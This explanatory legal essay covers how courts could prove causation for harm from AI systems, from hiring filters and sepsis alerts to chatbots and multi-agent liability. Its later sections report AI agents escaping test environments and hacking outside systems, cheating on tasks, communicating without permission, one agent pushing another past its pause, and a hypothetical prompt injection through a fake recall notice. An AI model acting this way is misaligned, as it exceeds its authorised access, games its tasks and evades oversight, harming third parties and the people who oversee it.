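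Researchers can now intervene inside a model instead of relying on what it writes. Karvonen and Marks identified patterns in the models' internal activity that corresponded to race and sex. When they removed these patterns, the differences in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points in every case. Because this method changes the tool and not the applicant, it comes closer to the comparison the law requires than any change to a résumé does. However, it requires access to the model's weights, and removing a pattern may affect more than the expert intends.

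### Would an American judge let the jury hear it?

In federal court, an expert can give an opinion based on a counterfactual explanation only if the judge first finds it reliable enough. The leading case is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects. The Supreme Court told judges to consider whether a method can be tested and has been, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, what standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. The list is flexible. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) requires judges to assess the reliability of testimony from experts who are not scientists as well.

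Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, use reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. An amendment in December 2023 made explicit that the party offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets each requirement.

A counterfactual explanation of the applicant's score of 13 would do well on some of the *Daubert* factors and badly on others:

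| Factor | How the explanation fares |
|---|---|
| Testing | Well. Either side can enter the changed data and check the new score |
| Peer review | Well for the published methods, badly for a company's own secret version |
| Error rate | Low on whether the score would change, if the expert has the right version of the tool. Unknown on whether a real applicant's data would have changed that way |
| Standards | Badly. Specialists have not agreed how to measure distance or choose among explanations |
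| General acceptance | Well as an account of the model's output, badly as an account of what caused a loss |

The greatest difficulty is *Daubert*'s requirement of "fit", that the evidence must bear on the question the court has to decide. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court added that a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. An expert could probably testify that the applicant would have passed with 12 years' experience, if that were relevant to the case. If the expert also said that the applicant didn't get the job because of the tool, the judge should exclude that opinion. To support it, the expert would need results from running the tool without the alleged fault, and the employer's records of what happened to people who passed with similar scores.

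State courts have their own rules. In California, where families have filed most of the chatbot suits, judges can exclude speculative expert opinions under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), and new scientific techniques must also be generally accepted. English judges have no equivalent checklist. They can refuse permission for expert evidence they do not need, and in a civil trial without a jury they can give a weak explanation little weight.

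### Explanations without an expert

Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply if no expert testifies. A manager might print out an AI system's explanation of why it rejected an applicant and read it to the jury without knowing how the system works. Or she might ask a chatbot months later why it had rejected the applicant, in which case the reply would be new text rather than a record of the original decision.

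To address this gap, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, drafted a new Rule 707. The first version covered "machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, and applied Rule 702's standards to it. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. A May 2026 redraft refers to artificial intelligence instead, keeps the four requirements and adds a duty to warn the other side. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as validation tests showing a low error rate.

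The note that accompanies the redraft says judges should consider whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances, whether the output can be reproduced, whether independent evaluators have tested the system, and how much the other side has learned about it. An employer's automated explanation could easily fall short on most of these, for instance if the employer had updated the tool since the rejection and no outsider had tested it. The note also advises that, in most cases, judges should reject the output of a process that nobody can explain, unless an expert shows how the system was trained and that its error rate is low.

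Neither rule would keep out the messages at the center of the chatbot cases. Adam Raine's parents want to show the jury what ChatGPT told their son, and the messages don't have to be accurate for that purpose. A rejected applicant can probably also use the employer's explanation against it, because the hearsay rules generally let a party introduce an opponent's statements.

Proposed Rule 707 has made little progress. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, some commenters saw no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. In written testimony for a hearing, published by US Courts (2026), one witness said he could find no case in which anyone had tried to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. The committee decided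 in May not to advance the rule, and in June its parent body sent the proposal back for more study, according to the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from a group that represents corporate defendants, says the committee scheduled an October symposium to consider whether it needs Rule 707. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. As of early December 2026, the rule is not in force. The committee's parent body next meets on January 5, 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Appellate Rules Committee Sets October Hybrid Meeting Date*.

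Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, has proposed treating statements by AI systems as hearsay, which witnesses generally cannot repeat in court as proof that it is true. In a summary reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he argues that the existing hearsay framework is well suited to sorting good AI evidence from bad. The committee had thought hearsay law a poor fit because its usual remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. That objection is weaker for a counterfactual explanation. If the company gives the other side's expert access to the version of the system it used, she can enter different data and see what happens, which may test the explanation better than questioning a witness would.

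## Can the AI's contribution be put into numbers?

Expert witnesses sometimes express causation as a number. Two such numbers are easy to confuse, and neither is a share of the damages. The probability of necessity is the chance that a harm would not have occurred without a particular cause, which is close to what a civil court has to decide. The degree of responsibility applies when everyone already agrees on what happened, and it measures how close an event came to being decisive.

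### How likely is it that the missing alert killed her?

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the chance that the harm would have been absent without the exposure, given that both in fact occurred. If p₁ is the risk of harm with the defect and p₀ is the risk without it, then under two assumptions it equals:

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Suppose that, in the sepsis case, the evidence gives these figures for patients like the one who died:

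| | With an alert | Without an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that staff treat in time | 70% | 20% |
| Risk of death if treated in time | 30% | 30% |
| Risk of death if not treated in time | 80% | 80% |
| Overall risk of death | 45% | 70% |

The last row combines the others. With an alert, the risk is 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 80% = 45%. Without one, it is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 80% = 70%. The probability of necessity is (70 − 45) / 70, or 36%. Of every 100 such patients, 70 die without an alert and 45 would have died with one, so an alert would have prevented 25 of the 70 deaths. Nobody can tell which 25 those are. A family with no other evidence would lose.

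The family would have a stronger case if the ward had responded to alerts faster. On these figures, the probability passes 50% only if staff treat patients in time after more than 90% of alerts. A developer can therefore escape liability for a serious defect because its customer responds slowly.

The formula's first assumption is that there is no confounding, meaning that nothing else makes patients without alerts more likely to die. If doctors order slow laboratory tests mainly for the sickest patients, a tool that fails when a result is pending will miss those patients, and in a simple comparison, deaths caused by their illness will appear to be caused by the defect.

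The formula also assumes that the defect never helps anyone. An alert might occasionally kill a patient, for instance by prompting staff to give her a drug she is allergic to. If so, the formula's 36% is only a minimum, and the true figure could be as high as 79%. But 79% would require that all 30 patients in every 100 who survived without an alert would have died with one, which no court would believe. Experts can often narrow the range if they know something about how the causes are connected. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops a method for cases where they know only part of the structure.

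Correcting for confounding can also help the claimant. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over a Mr. A, who chose to take a painkiller and died. In an experiment that assigned the drug at random, 16 of every 1,000 users and 14 of every 1,000 non-users died, so the formula gives only 12.5%. Outside the experiment, 1,000 people chose the drug and 2 died, while 1,000 declined it and 28 died. At the experiment's 1.4% death rate for non-users, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken the drug. Since 28 people who declined it did die, none of the users would have died without it. The drug therefore caused both users' deaths, and the probability of necessity is 100%.

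Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers. But AI developers may have both kinds of data, because they often test versions of a product on randomly chosen users and also keep records of ordinary use.

### Why courts ask for a doubled risk

The formula gives more than 50% exactly when p₁ is more than twice p₀. Many American courts have therefore looked for a relative risk (p₁ divided by p₀) above 2. In the sepsis case, the relative risk is 70 / 45, or about 1.6.

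The best-known statement of the rule is in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1995), decided by the Ninth Circuit after the Supreme Court sent the morning-sickness case back. The Ninth Circuit held that the families had to show that the drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects, although a lower figure might be enough with other evidence about a particular child. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* quotes a 1982 ruling on swine flu vaccine that used the same arithmetic. According to Schachtman Law, the Fifth Circuit applied the rule to medical care in 2009, when it read Texas law as requiring a doubled risk of a bad outcome, so the sepsis patient's family might lose there without reaching a jury.

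English judges are warier of the doubling rule. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), an office worker had developed mesothelioma after her employer exposed her to asbestos, which raised her risk by 18%. A judge in the Court of Appeal had said that claimants could prove causation by showing a doubled risk, but Lord Rodger said in the Supreme Court that courts should not follow that guidance. The claim succeeded under the *Fairchild* exception. It would have failed under the doubling rule, because an 18% increase in risk implies about a 15% chance (0.18 / 1.18) that the employer's asbestos caused the disease.

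A relative risk above 2 is reasonable evidence for a claimant if the study is sound and she resembles the people in it. A lower figure is not proof against her. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean ruling about smoking and lung cancer, points out that the formula gives only a lower bound on the probability of causation, so a figure below 2 does not by itself show whether causation is likely.

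Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, explain why the true figure can be much higher. They imagine a group of soldiers exposed to radiation in a nuclear test. Within 20 years, 24 of them develop leukemia, when only 18 would have done so without the radiation. The formula gives 6 / 24, or 25%. But two very different accounts fit these numbers:

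- The radiation caused six cases and had no effect on the other 18.
- The radiation brought every case forward by five years. Six of the men would otherwise have stayed free of leukemia until after the 20 years were up, and the other 18 would have become ill later than they did.

On the second account, the radiation harmed all 24 men. Studying more soldiers would not show which account is right, because both predict the same count. Greenland and Robins conclude that a 50% rule based on such counts is biased against claimants. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* likewise calls it a common fallacy to treat the excess rate as the probability that the exposure contributed to one person's illness. *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation* argues that claimants should not need a relative risk above 2.

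The objection is sound, but it helps some claimants more than others. A study that counts deaths within 30 days does not capture the harm to a patient whom an alert would have kept alive for three more weeks. The law would treat the defect as a cause of her earlier death, though the damages for three weeks would be small. Earlier onset matters more for depression or addiction, which a badly designed product might bring on years early.

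### Two likely links and an unlikely chain

The family in the sepsis case knows that staff did not treat the patient in time, a fact the 36% figure does not reflect. The family still has to prove two links in the causal chain.

1. *An alert would have led to timely treatment.* Of every 80 patients whom staff fail to treat in time without an alert, they would have failed 30 even with one. The alert would have made the difference for 50 of the 80, or 62.5%.
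2. *Timely treatment would have saved her.* Of every 80 patients who die after late treatment, 30 would have died anyway. Treatment would have saved 50 of the 80, again 62.5%.

If the links are independent, the chance that both hold is 0.625 × 0.625, or 39%. (This is slightly above 36% because it leaves out patients who died despite prompt treatment, whom an alert could not have helped.)

Here too, the family wins only if the judge takes the links one at a time instead of considering the whole chain. A judge who does so in effect rounds 62.5% up to certainty before moving to the next link. Lord Hoffmann defended rounding in *Re B* (2008), saying that the law works with only two values, 0 and 1, so a proven fact counts as having happened. But he was discussing past events, and it is less clear that a judge should also round each step in an account of what *would* have happened.

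The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made this puzzle famous in 1977. Rounding sometimes makes defendants pay for harm they probably did not cause, but without it, people with complicated cases could hardly ever win. Even if ten independent links are each 90% likely, the chance that all of them hold is only 35%. I think rounding is easier to defend for separate issues, such as whether the tool had a defect and whether the patient had sepsis, than for successive steps within the single question of what an alert would have changed.

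American jurors usually answer one question about causation, and standard instructions do not cover how to combine the links in a causal chain. Some states are stricter about chains built from circumstantial evidence. In *Nielsen v. City of Sarasota* (1960), Florida's Supreme Court held that a party may build one inference on another only if the first is the only reasonable inference from the evidence. A 62.5% chance that staff would have responded would not meet that standard.

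The 39% figure also depends on the two links being independent. The chance that both hold could be as high as 62.5% if the patients whom staff would have treated are largely the ones whom antibiotics would have saved, and as low as 25% if the two groups overlap as little as possible. Evidence about this particular ward may matter more than either figure. The nurse had already noticed the patient's racing pulse. If that raises the chance that an alert would have led to prompt treatment to 90%, the chance that both links hold rises to 56%, and the family wins on either approach.

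### What counts as an actual cause

The probability of necessity comes from groups of similar cases. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl wanted to define when one event caused another in a single case whose facts are known. Their definition starts from a model, which lists the relevant variables (whether the tool sent an alert, whether the nurse called a doctor) and states how each depends on the others. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, sets out conditions that amount to the following:

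1. The suspected cause and the harm both happened.
2. Changing the suspected cause prevents the harm, if necessary after changing some other facts as well.
3. If the suspected cause stays in place, the harm still occurs despite those other changes, even with any of the steps between cause and harm put back as they really were.
4. The cause includes nothing superfluous. Dropping a match can be the cause of a fire, but dropping a match and sneezing cannot.

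If step 2 needs no other changes, the suspected cause passes the but-for test. The other changes deal with overlapping causes, such as the two hiring filters that both wrongly rejected the same applicant. With filter B's score corrected, she is still rejected if A's error remains, but not if A's error is corrected too. A's error is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is B's.

Step 3 matters when the employer runs the filters in sequence and A discards the application before B sees it. If A had worked, B's fault would have led to a rejection, so B's fault passes step 2. But B never actually rejected her. If we restore that fact and keep A corrected, she goes through, so B's fault fails step 3 and is not a cause.

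The NESS test gives the same answers here. Halpern objects that it never defines when a set of conditions is "sufficient". In one of his examples, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. Poisoning the tea and drinking it still look sufficient for death, which would make Claire's act a cause. Richard Wright, who developed the test, replies that the set must also include the condition that Pamela was alive when the poison took effect. Halpern answers that the first two conditions are just as sufficient without the third, because she dies either way.

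Halpern's own definition needs careful modeling too. Suppose one factory releases 15 units of waste and another releases 13, and 14 units are enough to cause injury. The second factory's waste is not a cause if the first factory could release only 15 units or none, but it is a cause if the first could also have released 4. Halpern regards this dependence on the model as an advantage because it makes disagreements about the model explicit. A court would still have to decide which model is right, because the definition does not determine that.

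Computing the answer is a smaller problem. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents the first method guaranteed to find every actual cause in a model of this kind, and shows that it is practical for up to 15 variables. That would be enough for the events on the ward, but not for the inside of a large neural network. The paper uses a newer version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, which lets an expert hold other facts fixed but not change them. Under that version, the two filters' errors form a cause only together, and each error is part of that cause. Lawyers who cite the Halpern-Pearl definition should therefore say which version they mean.

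### Why degrees of responsibility are not shares of damages

An event either is or is not an actual cause. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* allows for degrees by giving each cause a score of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that must change before that cause becomes decisive. If a candidate wins 11–0, five voters must switch sides before any one of his remaining votes decides the result, so each voter's score is 1/6. If he wins 6–5, each of his six voters is already decisive and scores 1.

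The scores can add up to almost anything:

| Case | k | Score for each cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 vote | 5 | 1/6 | 183% |
| 6–5 vote | 0 | 1 | 600% |
| Two hiring filters, each enough to reject | 1 | 1/2 | 100% |
| Three vendors each wrongly add 40 points, and the account freezes at 70 | 1 | 1/2 | 150% |
| Missing alert and nurse's failure to call a doctor, if either an alert or a call would have saved the patient | 0 | 1 | 200% |

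The totals vary because several events can each be decisive for the same harm. But damages are a fixed sum, and the percentages juries assign have to add up to 100.

An expert could rescale the scores to give the developer and the nurse 50% each. But if the model also included a doctor who skipped his evening round, and that round would have saved the patient, each of the three would get a third. The developer's share would fall only because the model covered the ward in more detail.

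Halpern himself calls the definition naive. It can give a score of 1/2 to a voter with one vote, alongside a voter who controls 1,000 votes and may split them. Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which averages the score over the situations that a person thought possible, or should have. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle is loaded and nobody knows which, only the marksman with that rifle is responsible for the death, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. The degree of blame is closer to the legal idea of foreseeability, though a court would need a source for the probabilities.

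Population statistics have the same problem with totals. Greenland and Robins note that some lung cancers develop only with both asbestos exposure and smoking, so the fractions attributable to each can add up to more than one. If each responsible party paid its fraction, the victim could receive more than she lost. No court is known to have divided damages by degree of responsibility, and a judge would have good reason to refuse.

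### Do chatbots raise the risk of suicide or delusions?

Population studies are the usual way to prove general causation. Wagner (2024), in *Causal AI*, describes general causation as forward-looking because it concerns types of events rather than a single case. As of early December 2026, no published study is known to have measured how much chatbot use raises the risk of suicide or psychosis.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These figures don't show whether ChatGPT was a cause, because about 5% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year.

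Other studies come somewhat closer. Roy Perlis and colleagues reported in 2026 that, in a survey of more than 20,000 American adults, daily users of generative AI had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. Depressed people may turn to chatbots more, and even if the whole difference were causal, the formula would attribute less than a quarter of the daily users' depression to AI. In a 2025 experiment by MIT and OpenAI, nearly 1,000 people used a chatbot for four weeks, and those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, and had no group without a chatbot.

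The best evidence on delusions comes from Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues, who searched the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients. They found 38 whose chatbot use appeared to have had harmful consequences, often by reinforcing delusions. This supports the claim that a chatbot can worsen an existing illness. It can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because clinicians do not routinely ask about chatbots and there was no comparison group.

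Chatbots may also prevent some suicides. In a 2024 study of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, 30 said it had stopped them from attempting suicide. Their accounts are hard to check, but if any are true, the assumption that the exposure never helps is false. A study could then find equal suicide rates among users and non-users even though chatbots had caused some deaths and prevented others.

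Existing studies could not support a claim that chatbots cause suicide the way asbestos causes mesothelioma, but families may not need that kind of proof. Courts demand population studies for chemicals because nobody can observe how a chemical caused one person's cancer, whereas people already know that words can push someone toward suicide. In 2017, a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for pressing her boyfriend by phone to go through with his suicide, and the prosecution did not need a study of how often such pressure works. Delusions in a person with no history of mental illness are a harder case, because experts disagree about whether conversation alone can produce them.

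Comparing users with non-users would also fail to isolate the effect of particular design choices, which most of these lawsuits are about. It would be better to compare people who had different versions of the same chatbot, and developers may already have that data from their own tests. Deaths would be too rare to show much. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. At that rate, in a month's test with a million users of each version, there would be roughly 12 deaths on one version and 24 on the other if the worse version doubled the risk. That difference is barely distinguishable from chance. Conversations that a safety filter flags are far more common, and a claimant could ask in discovery how often they occurred under each version.

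## What changes when AI agents act on their own and pass work to one another?

When an AI system's output leads to harm, a person such as a nurse, recruiter or driver has often acted on that output first. An AI agent can go from an instruction to a harmful act without anyone intervening. It works through dozens or hundreds of steps, using tools and accounts, and often passes parts of the job to other agents, which other companies may have built.

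One part of the proof is easier when an agent acts on its own. If an agent in the sepsis case could order the antibiotics itself, the family would not have to show what a nurse would have done with an alert. But they might have to trace the failure through hundreds of steps that nobody watched and work out which company's agent took the step that caused it.

### Four ways to lose a batch of medicine

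Suppose a medicine wholesaler runs its warehouse with agents from several companies. A stock agent tracks what is on the shelves, and a quality agent checks temperature records. A supervisor agent must stop any order to destroy goods worth more than $50,000 until a manager approves it. One night, a disposal machine destroys a sound batch worth $200,000. Any of these could have happened:

- *Two sufficient commands.* The supervisor agent is offline. The stock agent and the quality agent each wrongly order the machine to destroy the batch, and one order is enough. Neither order is a but-for cause, but both are causes under the NESS test, like the errors of the two hiring filters.
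- *A command overtaken by another.* The machine acts on the stock agent's order. The quality agent's order arrives two minutes later, when there is nothing left to destroy. Only the stock agent's order caused the loss, but a log that lists both orders without showing when the machine acted would not reveal that.
- *A halt never sent.* The stock agent alone gives the wrong order, and the supervisor agent, which is running, does not stop it. Both failures are but-for causes. The log has an entry for the order and none for the missing halt, so an investigator has to know what the supervisor agent should have done.
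- *A planted instruction.* The stock agent looks up the batch on a supplier's website, where a stranger has hidden a fake recall notice for AI agents to find. The agent follows it and orders the destruction.

In the last case, the stock agent's developer will blame the stranger, whose wrongdoing was deliberate. But researchers have warned of such attacks, called prompt injection, since at least 2023. A developer whose agent reads web pages has much the same reason to guard against them as the decorator in *Stansbie v Troman* had to lock the door. The wholesaler would still have to prove that a reasonable safeguard would have stopped this notice. An expert could test that by repeatedly showing the agent the page, with and without the safeguard.

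If one company supplied all the agents, the wholesaler would seldom need to know which one failed, because the same defendant would be responsible for all of them. The differences matter most when the agents came from different companies, each of which can blame the others.

### The intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no human directed the agents to do this. But several human decisions contributed. OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and without the software that monitors models' written reasoning. The tests had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had solved before. OpenAI also restarted the tests after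 an outage in early July, although in late May an internal team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled the outage did not realize how significant this behavior was.

OpenAI named four patterns of behavior as causes: the agents cheated on tasks, kept going when a task seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. It also blamed missing safeguards and its own slow response to early warnings. In one exchange, an agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorization, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. Some other agents refused to take part.

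*The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) reports that about 700 agents were involved in the Hugging Face breach. Removing any one of them would probably have changed little, so it would be hard to show that a particular agent was a but-for cause. A claimant suing OpenAI does not need to show that, and can instead compare what happened with what would have happened if OpenAI had run the same tests with the safeguards it should have used. OpenAI has published evidence that helps with this comparison. In later tests, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That evidence is less conclusive, because an alert prevents harm only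 if someone acts on it, and OpenAI admits that earlier signals should have triggered a faster response.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment. Anthropic also blamed the lack of real-time monitoring, and thought that instructions with clear limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

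Factual causation is fairly easy to prove here, even though each model took many steps by itself. None of the three intrusions would have happened if the connection had been closed. Anthropic and Irregular could both be liable if each should have checked the connection.

It is harder to say how much the models' own behavior contributed. In one incident, an older model continued its attack after recognizing in its written reasoning that the target was real, while in another a newer model stopped. Anthropic's July account described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make the models behave as intended. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* named two alignment problems alongside the operational failure: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. It also mentioned an incident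 at the UK AI Security Institute, where a Claude model took unauthorized actions online after testers had deliberately given it internet access. That incident supports the later account because a connection left open by mistake cannot explain it.

So far, outsiders have had limited means of checking these explanations. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from July 7 to July 13, which excluded the warning signs in May. Anthropic told Congressman Greg Casar that its usual safeguards would have prevented its three incidents. Casar objected that nobody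 outside the company could evaluate that claim while it withheld the logs. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR much wider access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in September the company also disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed.

### Can a company say that the agent acted alone?

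The best-known attempt at this defense is Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. In 2022, the chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to travel to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, but he had to apply before flying. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. It ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt $812.02, including fees.

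*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision that does not bind other courts, and its causal question was simple because Moffatt read the chatbot's answer and bought the ticket himself. If his own AI agent had read the answer and bought the ticket, a court would have to decide whether he had relied on a statement he never saw.

California lawmakers considered *Moffatt* when they debated AB 316, the bill that barred the autonomy defense. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant succeeding with the defense, so the bill was mainly preventive. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that judges might read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Amendments in September 2025 clarified which defenses and evidence remain available, according to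 the California Legislature's *AB 316*.

California Civil Code section 1714.46, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers those who use AI as well as those who develop it. So if the loss of the batch left a patient without medicine and she sued the wholesaler, it could not use the autonomy defense either. The law still allows defendants to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and if an agent does something very strange, that argument may achieve much of what the barred defense would have. A judge will have to separate "nobody could have expected this" from "the agent did it by itself", which may be difficult when the same evidence supports both.

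On September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, arguing that the company is responsible for its agents' conduct (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone else to (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

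Section 1714.46 stops OpenAI from blaming its agents, but it does not prove that OpenAI knew what they were doing. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's allegation that the company knew hundreds of agents were running without proper safeguards. Even if that is true, OpenAI may not have known that they would enter Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says it discovered the connection on July 20, a week after the main intrusion. OpenAI may also argue that the section does not apply, because it refers to harm "to the plaintiff" and LASST is not Hugging Face. But *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST wants an order to stop the agents from hacking again. For that order, the risk of another intrusion may matter more than the exact cause of the last one.

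California itself sued OpenAI over the incident on November 16, as Lopez notes. As of early December 2026, no ruling on causation is known in either case. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

English law has no equivalent of AB 316 but may not need one. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considers that a system's autonomy is often irrelevant to what caused the loss. A later event that breaks the chain of causation is usually a free human choice or an extraordinary natural event, and an AI system is not a person. An English court should therefore find it easier to treat an agent's act as part of the risk that its developer or user created. The defendant could still argue that this kind of harm was unforeseeable.

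### Should a company answer for an agent as it does for an employee?

An employer is generally liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Some scholars would apply similar reasoning to AI agents. In 2024, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued that the law should treat AI programs as risky agents without intentions and hold the people and companies behind them to objective standards of conduct. Under a full version of the employer rule, the wholesaler would have to prove only that the stock agent acted below the required standard and that this caused the loss, not that anyone at the developer was careless.

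American law does not currently support treating software as a legal agent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) classifies computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. An agency relationship also requires both sides to consent, and software cannot consent. In *Mobley*, the alleged agent was Workday, not its software.

A more practical objection is that a limit on the employer rule could hurt victims. An employer is generally not liable when an employee acts for personal purposes unrelated to the job. OpenAI reports that some of its agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and information for the group. A company could argue that such agents were acting outside their assigned work, which would restore much of the defense that California has just abolished.

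Courts would also have to decide who counts as the employer. If the user does, the wholesaler would be liable to others for a defect in software it bought in good faith, and would then have to recover the money from the developer.

In October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a narrower proposal, the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to Lopez, it would make the companies behind AI agents liable when those agents hack into other people's systems. Depending on its final wording, it might spare claimants from proving what the company knew, but they would still have to show which company's agent did the damage.

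### Finding the agent and the step

When agents from several companies share a task and it fails, someone has to search the log for the error. Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025 by Shaokun Zhang and colleagues, tests whether language models can do this. Given the log of a failed task, the model must name the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error occurred. The best methods identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

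Scores for identifying the step have since improved. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025), which prompts a model to reason about what would have happened after a different action, reported 47.5% on the benchmark's automatically generated logs and 29.3% on its harder, hand-built ones. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, reran the original methods with an open model, Qwen2.5-72B, and scored at best 51.1% for identifying the agent and 33.7% for the step. Today's strongest models may well do better. At these rates, a language model's opinion on which agent was responsible would barely meet the balance of probabilities, and its opinion on which step was responsible would fall well short.

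The benchmark also attributes each failure to a single agent. Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of its logs, an agent responsible for checking or coordinating the others stayed silent through the decisive error and was not named as the culprit. In the warehouse, this would mean blaming the stock agent without mentioning the supervisor agent that should have stopped it.

### How Audita works

Du and Chen's own system, Audita, combines a secure record of what agents tell one another with a method for working out which messages mattered. It has five parts:

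1. *Signed messages.* Each agent signs every message with a cryptographic key, and states which earlier messages it is acting on and what effect it intends. The system seals the messages into a shared record, so that anyone can detect later changes.
2. *A check that the effect arrived.* Audita rules out any command whose effect never reached the harm. The quality agent's late order to destroy the batch drops out here.
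3. *Graded responsibility.* Audita scores the remaining candidates from 0 to 1, using a version of Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual cause. Two orders that were each sufficient score 1/2. The stock agent's order and the missing halt each score 1, because correcting either would have saved the batch.
4. *Replay.* Audita reruns the events without the suspected cause, and reports it as a cause only if the risk of harm falls by a set amount.
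5. *A separate finding of breach.* Audita compares each agent's conduct with a list of duties that the operator registered in advance.

Audita treats breach and causation separately, so it can report that an agent broke a rule but made no difference to the harm, or that it contributed to the harm without breaking any rule. Negligence law draws the same distinction. Du and Chen offer the result as evidence for courts and insurers, not as a division of liability.

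In the main experiment, three agents solved each school math problem, and an aggregator combined their answers. The researchers deliberately introduced faults and compared each method's scores with the true scores. An error of 0 would mean an exact match.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Language model asked who was at fault | 0.589 |
| Changing one message at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley values, a way of dividing credit from game theory | 0.223 |
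| Audita without the finding of breach | 0.408 |
| Audita with the correct answers available | 0.170 |
| Audita without the correct answers | 0.159 |

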